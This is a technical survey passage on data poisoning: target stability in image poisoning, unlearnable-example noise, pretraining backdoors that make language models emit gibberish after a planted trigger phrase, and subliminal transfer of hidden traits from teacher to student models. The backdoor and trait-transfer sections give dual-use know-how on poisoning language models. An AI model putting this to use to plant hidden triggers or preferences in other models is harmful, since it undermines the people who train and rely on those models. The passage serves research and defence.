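$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_{m,n}(x^{t})=y^{t}\},$$

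where $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after epoch $n$, $y^{t}$ is the target's correct label, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. They call this ergodic prediction accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 epochs, so the score is the share of 4,000 checks that the image passes. It is close to 1 only if nearly every network learns the image early and does not lose it again.

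They then attacked the 50 images in each class with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83 percent on the low-scoring ones. Attacks failed in 56 of 72 attempts on a car with a score of 0.9988, but in only 7 on another with a score of 0.6775. The gap between high- and low-scoring images was much smaller for cats and dogs, which clean networks classify less accurately.

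A network's confidence in an image at the end of training does not predict how easy the image is to attack, although it takes less computation to measure than how reliably networks classify the image during training. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that clean networks labeled correctly with at least 99.8 percent confidence on average. The networks had classified one group more reliably during training. Attacks that aimed for "bird" succeeded 47 percent of the time on that group and 91 percent on the other, although the networks' final confidence was, if anything, slightly higher for the second group.

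*Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives some support for combining epochs and seeds in one score, even though they are different sources of variation. In its tests on language classifiers, the sentences whose labels changed between seeds were largely the same ones whose labels changed between checkpoints of a single run. One network might therefore be enough for a rough score, although a result for sentences may not hold for photographs.

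Adding more poisons does not make up for a steady target. For the ten steadiest images in one test, raising the budget from 1 percent of the training data to 5 percent (2,500 poisons) increased the success rate only from 64 to 73 percent. For the ten least steady, a budget of 0.1 percent (50 poisons) was enough for 70 percent. The score predicts little, however, when the attack is strong enough to work on almost every target. With dogs as the easy case and a 1 percent budget, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of steady targets and 99 percent of unsteady ones. The gap widened as the budget shrank, with rates of 74 and 96 percent at a 0.5 percent budget and 26 and 66 percent at 0.1 percent.

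These comparisons use the extremes, which makes the score look more useful than it is for an ordinary image. On random targets under gradient matching, the correlation between the score and success was −0.144, so the score explains only about 2 percent of the variation in success. It can identify unusually hard or easy targets but barely predicts success for those in between. The first version of the paper reported the same pattern on TinyImageNet, based on only a handful of images in one class, but the revised version reports that the score is much less predictive there. Xu and colleagues suggest that more classes and less separable features make clean training less stable.

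The attacks were also white-box, so the results do not show whether an image that is easy to poison on one architecture is easy on another.

Because the score ignores the intended class, Xu and colleagues add a second measure. They take a clean network with parameters $\theta_c$ and look for the smallest single step down the gradient of the attacker's loss that gives the target the intended label:

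$$\delta=\min\big\{\eta>0:\ F\big(x^{t},\theta_c-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_c)\big)\ \text{puts the target in the intended class}\big\}.$$

A target that needs a longer step should be harder to poison. For ships, the average step was 0.119 for the intended class where poisoning succeeded least often and 0.085 for the one where it succeeded most often. The order was as expected for eight of the ten kinds of target, but it was reversed for horses, with 0.106 for the hardest class and 0.137 for the easiest. A theoretical lower bound on the necessary poison budget also gave the wrong order for two of the ten. Both measures take seconds to compute on an existing network, so they are convenient for a first guess.

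### Targets that need no poison

When a network's prediction for an image varies between training runs, the network may assign the image to the attacker's intended class even if nobody has touched the training data. How often this happens depends on how much the prediction varies, which researchers have studied separately from poisoning.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 data 60,000 times, changing only the seed. With 64 epochs of training, overall accuracy varied little, averaging 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Yet one test image was classified correctly in 36.2 percent of the runs and another in 60.7 percent. Both were classified correctly in 21.83 percent, close to the 21.97 percent expected if the two outcomes were independent. Jordan found this near-independence across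 the test set once training was long enough. A network that misclassifies one particular image is therefore not worse in general, and its owner could not detect that error from its overall accuracy.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared identical training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and found that predictions disagreed even on correctly classified images, though less than on misclassified ones. In medical risk models, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that decisions changed mostly for patients whose predicted risk was near the treatment threshold.

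Take the image that Jordan's networks got right only 36.2 percent of the time. If most of the wrong answers were "ship", an attacker who chose "ship" as the intended class could report a success rate above 50 percent with poisons that do nothing. The remedy is to train clean networks with the same recipe and count how often they make the same error. If $q_i$ is that share, the poisons' own contribution is the average of

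$$p_i-q_i.$$

The correction is small for random targets and an accurate network. A network with 95 percent accuracy puts about 0.6 percent of random targets in any particular wrong class. The correction matters more when the network is inaccurate, as in the frozen-feature benchmark, or when the experimenter deliberately chose unsteady images.

Xu and colleagues chose such images for half of their sample. Before comparing intended classes, they removed every pair of target and intended class for which any clean network had assigned the target to that class at the end of training. This removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, or about one in eight. The rule is strict because a single clean network is enough to exclude a pair, and clean networks probably assigned many of the excluded targets to the intended class only rarely.

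They describe this screening for the comparison of intended classes, and it is less clear whether it applies to the gap between steady and unsteady airplanes. Even if it does, it could not explain much of that gap. If all 1,135 pairs came from the 4,500 with unsteady targets, airplanes made up a proportional share of them, and the attack had succeeded on every one, removing them would lower the 93.83 percent success rate only to about 92 percent.

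The frozen-feature tests had a better control because Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Unsteady targets were still easier to poison. Bullseye succeeded on 94.7 percent of the unsteady targets and 49.8 percent of the steady ones, while collision succeeded on 28.4 percent of the unsteady targets and 1.2 percent of the steady ones.

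This control does not cover every doubtful success. One car in the from-scratch test had a score of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never recognized it, and the attack on it succeeded in 71 of 72 attempts. The poisons determined which wrong label the car received, but an attacker who only wanted the car to go unrecognized would not have needed them.

### Why one attack scores 26 percent and 79 percent

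In the standardized benchmark, gradient matching had an average success rate of 26 percent when victim models were trained from scratch. Xu and colleagues report a rate three times as high for the same attack on the same dataset.

| | Benchmark | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 26% | 78.94% |
| Poison budget | 1% (500 images) | 1% |
| Perturbation bound | 8/255 | Not stated |
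| Victim's training | 200 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Victim's architecture | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | ResNet-18 |
| Targets | 100, from random classes | 100 airplanes, each with nine intended classes |

The poison budget cannot explain the difference. (Xu and colleagues write the budget as $\varepsilon$, which most other papers use for the perturbation bound, so their "$\varepsilon=1\%$" is not a limit on pixel changes.) The choice of airplanes cannot explain it either, because airplanes were among the hardest targets in their own larger experiment.

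Architecture explains part of the gap. The benchmark's 26 percent is the average of 45 percent on ResNet-18, 25 percent on MobileNetV2 and 8 percent on VGG11. Only the ResNet-18 result is comparable, and the gap on that architecture is still 34 points.

A looser perturbation bound and shorter training together most likely explain the rest. Xu and colleagues ran the code published by Geiping and colleagues, who did most of their CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255 and reached about 90 percent on ResNet-18 with that bound and 40 epochs. He and colleagues trained their victim models for 160 epochs and got 73 percent at 16/255 and 35 percent at 8/255. If Xu and colleagues kept the looser bound, it probably contributed more than the number of epochs, but no experiment has changed the two one at a time between these setups.

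### Which targets count

Xu and colleagues argue in their revised version that averaging over random targets hides the worst case, the images that are easiest to poison. Those images matter to a defender who must protect every image. An attacker who is free to choose his target will also look for them, and he can do so before making any poisons because computing the score requires only clean training runs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the added risk small, because an attacker could already try several targets and keep the one that worked.

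How freely an attacker can choose a target depends on what he wants. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a scanner to label his luggage as safe. He can't pick an arbitrary image from the test set, but he may be able to pick the suitcase. Someone who wants a system to misidentify a particular person's face can't choose a different target, and if the system's classification of that face is hard to change, even the average success rate overstates his chances.

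The worst case is harder to measure than the average. With enough targets, some image will always be so close to a boundary that almost any disturbance moves it across. The highest success rate in a large sample will therefore approach 100 percent for nearly every attack, which makes it little use for judging any of them. Selecting the most successful attacks also tends to overstate how well they work. An attack with a true success rate of 80 percent will work on all eight victims 17 percent of the time, so some of the airplane attacks that never failed would fail on further victims. An experimenter can correct for this by training new victims on the selected attacks. A more informative measure than the single best result would be the share of targets on which an attack succeeds at least nine times in ten, after subtracting the clean-network baseline.

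For unknown victims, the distinction could change how to interpret the low success rates. In the benchmark, gradient matching succeeded in 8 of 100 trials on VGG11. Only one VGG11 was trained for each target, so the results can't distinguish between two explanations. The attack may have a small chance of success on every target, or it may succeed almost every time on those 8. In the second case, an attacker who could recognize such targets in advance would have little need for poisons that transfer well on average.

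## Poisons that cross between models more easily

Poisons made on one ResNet-18 can fail on a second ResNet-18, yet some other changes to training data work on many different networks. One possible explanation is that a poison transfers when it uses a pattern that most models would learn anyway, and fails when it depends on one model's features or parameters. This explanation is circular unless we can tell which patterns most models learn without checking whether the poison transferred. Three kinds of altered data allow at least a partial test.

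### Noise that makes a dataset useless

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted people to be able to post photographs that nobody could use to train a classifier. (The first author is not the Huang who led the work on MetaPoison.) The person who alters the data is now protecting it, and success means that the victim does badly on all ordinary test images. The researchers change every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel and choose the noise $\delta_i$ to make the training loss as small as possible:

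$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here the attacker and the victim minimize the same loss, whereas in a targeted attack they minimize different ones. The attacker trains a surrogate for a few steps, shifts the pixels to lower the loss, and repeats this until the surrogate makes few errors on the noisy images. A victim network trained on these images can predict the labels from the noise, so it can reach a low loss without learning much about what the photographs show. The noise can differ for every image, or all images in a class can share one pattern.

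Huang, Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to generate the noise, then trained four architectures on the altered CIFAR-10. The table gives each architecture's accuracy on clean test images, where random guessing would score 10 percent.

| Victim | Clean training data | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 20% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 19% | 13% |
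| DenseNet-121 | 95% | 20% | 15% |
| VGG-11 | 91% | 29% | 17% |

The separate noise lost only about a sixth of its effect on VGG-11 compared with ResNet-18. Gradient matching, with the same surrogate architecture and bound, fell from 45 percent on ResNet-18 to 8 percent on VGG-11. But the noise covers the whole dataset, while gradient matching altered one percent of it, so the two attacks differ in more than the kind of pattern.

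Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, took the noise from five versions of such attacks, gave each piece the label of its image, and fitted a linear model to the noise alone. The model correctly classified 100 percent of the noise for four of the versions, including the one by Huang, Ma and colleagues, and 91.5 percent for the fifth. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy was 49.9 percent. The noise is therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in pixel space can sort nearly all of it by class.

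A rough calculation shows how such faint noise can dominate. Suppose that every image in a class carries the same random arrangement of +8/255 and −8/255 over its 3,072 pixel values. A linear detector that adds up the pixels with matching signs gets

$$3{,}072\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 96$$

from the pattern. The photograph's own pixels mostly cancel in this sum. If they typically differ from their average by a quarter of the range, they contribute only about $0.25\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx14$. A network with a fully connected first layer can compute this sum directly. The convolutional networks in the table start with small patches of the image, so they would have to combine the evidence from many patches in later layers. Test images carry no noise, so a network that relies on it has nothing to go on.

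Yu and colleagues tested whether separability is the reason the noise works or only a side effect of the optimization. They generated linearly separable noise from random numbers, without a surrogate, and found it as damaging as optimized noise. For ImageNet, this took seconds instead of dozens of hours. Noise made without a network cannot overfit to one, so this is good evidence that a simple shared pattern is enough to make the noise work.

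### Where the shortcut fails

The effect of even a simple pattern depends on how the victim trains the model. When Huang, Ma and colleagues gave each class its own random noise, the network first learned something useful from the photographs, so a victim who stopped training at about epoch 15 could avoid most of the damage. Their optimized noise, however, kept accuracy below 23 percent throughout training.

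Adversarial training is a stronger defense. Before each update, it changes the training images slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, which discourages the network from relying on faint patterns. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that their noise withstood it less well than it withstood ordinary augmentation, and later methods, such as the one in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), aim to make noise that survives it. Augmentation can also weaken noise, and Yu and colleagues had to add a processing step to keep their synthetic noise effective against it.

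The noise can also fail when the victim model learns without labels. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022), error-minimizing noise cut the accuracy of ordinary supervised training from 93.8 to 14.7 percent. When the network learned its features without labels, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. This fits the hypothesis well, because the shortcut links noise to labels, and feature learning without labels does not use that link.

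*When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that some pre-trained vision transformers kept more than 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on data with one earlier kind of noise. The noise is probably less useful to them as a shortcut because they already have features that separate the classes. Whether a model learns a pattern may therefore depend on the model's earlier training as well as on how simple the pattern is.

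Architecture also still has some effect. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) found similar losses of accuracy on four architectures not used to make its noise, but *DiffUE* (2026) reports that changing the architecture weakens unlearnable noise and attributes this to differences in the networks' features. Optimized noise may combine a shortcut that any network can use with details that suit the surrogate.

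### Fixed triggers across model sizes

A language model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from the text before it. If an attacker plants documents in which a rare phrase always precedes a certain kind of text, a model has to learn that link to predict the documents well. The attacker can choose the phrase by hand, so he doesn't need a surrogate model. This kind of poison is called a backdoor, and to use it, he must later get the phrase into the model's input.

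*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many documents such an attack needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much data. In each model's training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

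The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, about 22 times less. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 marks a noticeable breakdown, and models trained with 250 or 500 poisons ended with rises above 200. The attack also worked with a new seed, a change that had nearly stopped the bullseye poisons.

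Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another explanation is that clean data do little to counteract the link between the trigger phrase and the poisoned behavior, whereas clean frog photographs do counteract a poison that aims to relabel a frog. Ordinary documents do not contain the trigger phrase, so even a tiny share of poisons can teach the model the link. The results for the two smaller models fit this account, since a fourfold change in the amount of clean data made little difference. Clean data can still have some effect, however. In a related test on Pythia, an open family of language models, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

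The main experiment provides little evidence about architecture because all 72 models were dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers also did not vary the optimizer. They did find that the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the training data when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through a commercial service that does not disclose its full recipe. But those tests used other behaviors and another stage of training, so they can't show how much less effective a fixed set of poisons becomes when the architecture changes. The training recipe may matter more than the network, as it did for the clean-label image backdoor, which still worked on a new ResNet but failed when training included flips and crops. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that usually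 follows pretraining.

### A trait that passes through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered subliminal learning, an effect that depends much more on the particular model. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers. They then trained a student model, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the lists. The student often named the owl as its favorite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a repetition with cats in which the student chose "cat" 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for a student of an unbiased teacher.

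Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student model that starts with the same parameters as its teacher. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, according to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

The reason is easy to see for a squared-error loss. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through one small step $d$. Its outputs on some unrelated inputs then change by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$ toward those outputs, which is approximately

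$$s=\alpha J^{\top}Jd,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^{\top}s=\alpha\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge0.$$

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step followed the gradient of its own loss, $d=-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_T$, the student's step changes that loss by about

$$\nabla\mathcal L_T^{\top}s=-\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\lVert Jd\rVert^2.$$

The student moves toward the trait unless the teacher's step left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. Gradient matching relies on a similar alignment that may not occur in the victim's training run, but here the shared starting point guarantees it.

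A student with different initial parameters has a different matrix $J'$, and most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait. Its step can then have a positive or negative inner product with $d$, so the guarantee no longer holds, though the theorem does not show that transfer is impossible. The theorem also covers only one small step, while *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the effect in a small digit classifier to alignment that lasts over many steps. That classifier has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones, and the student learns from the spare outputs on images of pure noise.

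### How much the shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared initialization. Learned skills can show the same dependence. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers improved letter counting by 16.8 points in a student from the same base model. A student from another model family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

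To separate the possible causes, Tang and colleagues used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia that differ in initialization, the order of pretraining data, or both. They counted how often a student of a biased teacher gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only those runs.

| What differs between the base models | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
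|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Initialization | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is far beyond chance, so a shared initialization is not necessary. But the effect is much weaker without one, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In the OLMo family, models with the same initialization but different pretraining data did no better than models with the same data but different initializations. The effect may depend on how similar two models are after pretraining, which a shared initialization promotes but does not guarantee.

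Sharing every parameter does not guarantee transfer either. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning vanished when the student trained all its parameters instead of a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to fixed parameters. It also depended on the prompt, as one student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9 percent without it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that adapters are the cause. When they trained on 25,800 number lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a student with the smallest adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Data that seems harmless under one training recipe can therefore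 still transfer a preference under another.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) reports a related effect that carries over between model families, which complicates the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues cite later work that attributes this transfer to faint traces of meaning left in the text. If that is correct, the effect may rely on a pattern that many models share.

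### Does the hypothesis hold?

Unlearnable noise is the best evidence that poisons transfer more easily when they exploit simple patterns that most models learn. Researchers have measured how simple the noise is and how it affects several architectures, and noise made without a surrogate model also works. The explanation that networks prefer this shortcut because it is simple is an inference, though a well-supported one. The noise fails under label-free training and on pre-trained networks, so "most models" here means most models trained in a similar way.

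The measurements for fixed triggers cover model size, seed and the amount of clean data. Fixed triggers would plausibly also transfer to very different architectures, because the link between phrase and response is simple, but Souly and colleagues did not measure how easily other kinds of models learn that link.

Results on subliminal learning suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Any language model can learn these frequencies, but learning them changes a student's favorite animal only if its parameters happen to connect the frequencies to the animal, and that connection seems to differ between models.

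The same distinction may explain why targeted poisons are fragile. Almost any network can learn to label five altered ships "ship", but the attacker also needs this to change the label of the frog. Feature collision, for example, connects the ships to the frog in the surrogate's features, and another network may not have that connection. Unlearnable noise and fixed triggers don't need one, because they work once the model learns the added pattern. This version of the hypothesis fits all three cases better, but it remains an inference. The cases also differ from targeted poisoning in the share of altered data, the attacker's goal and the attacker's control over later inputs, and any of these could explain part of the difference in transfer.
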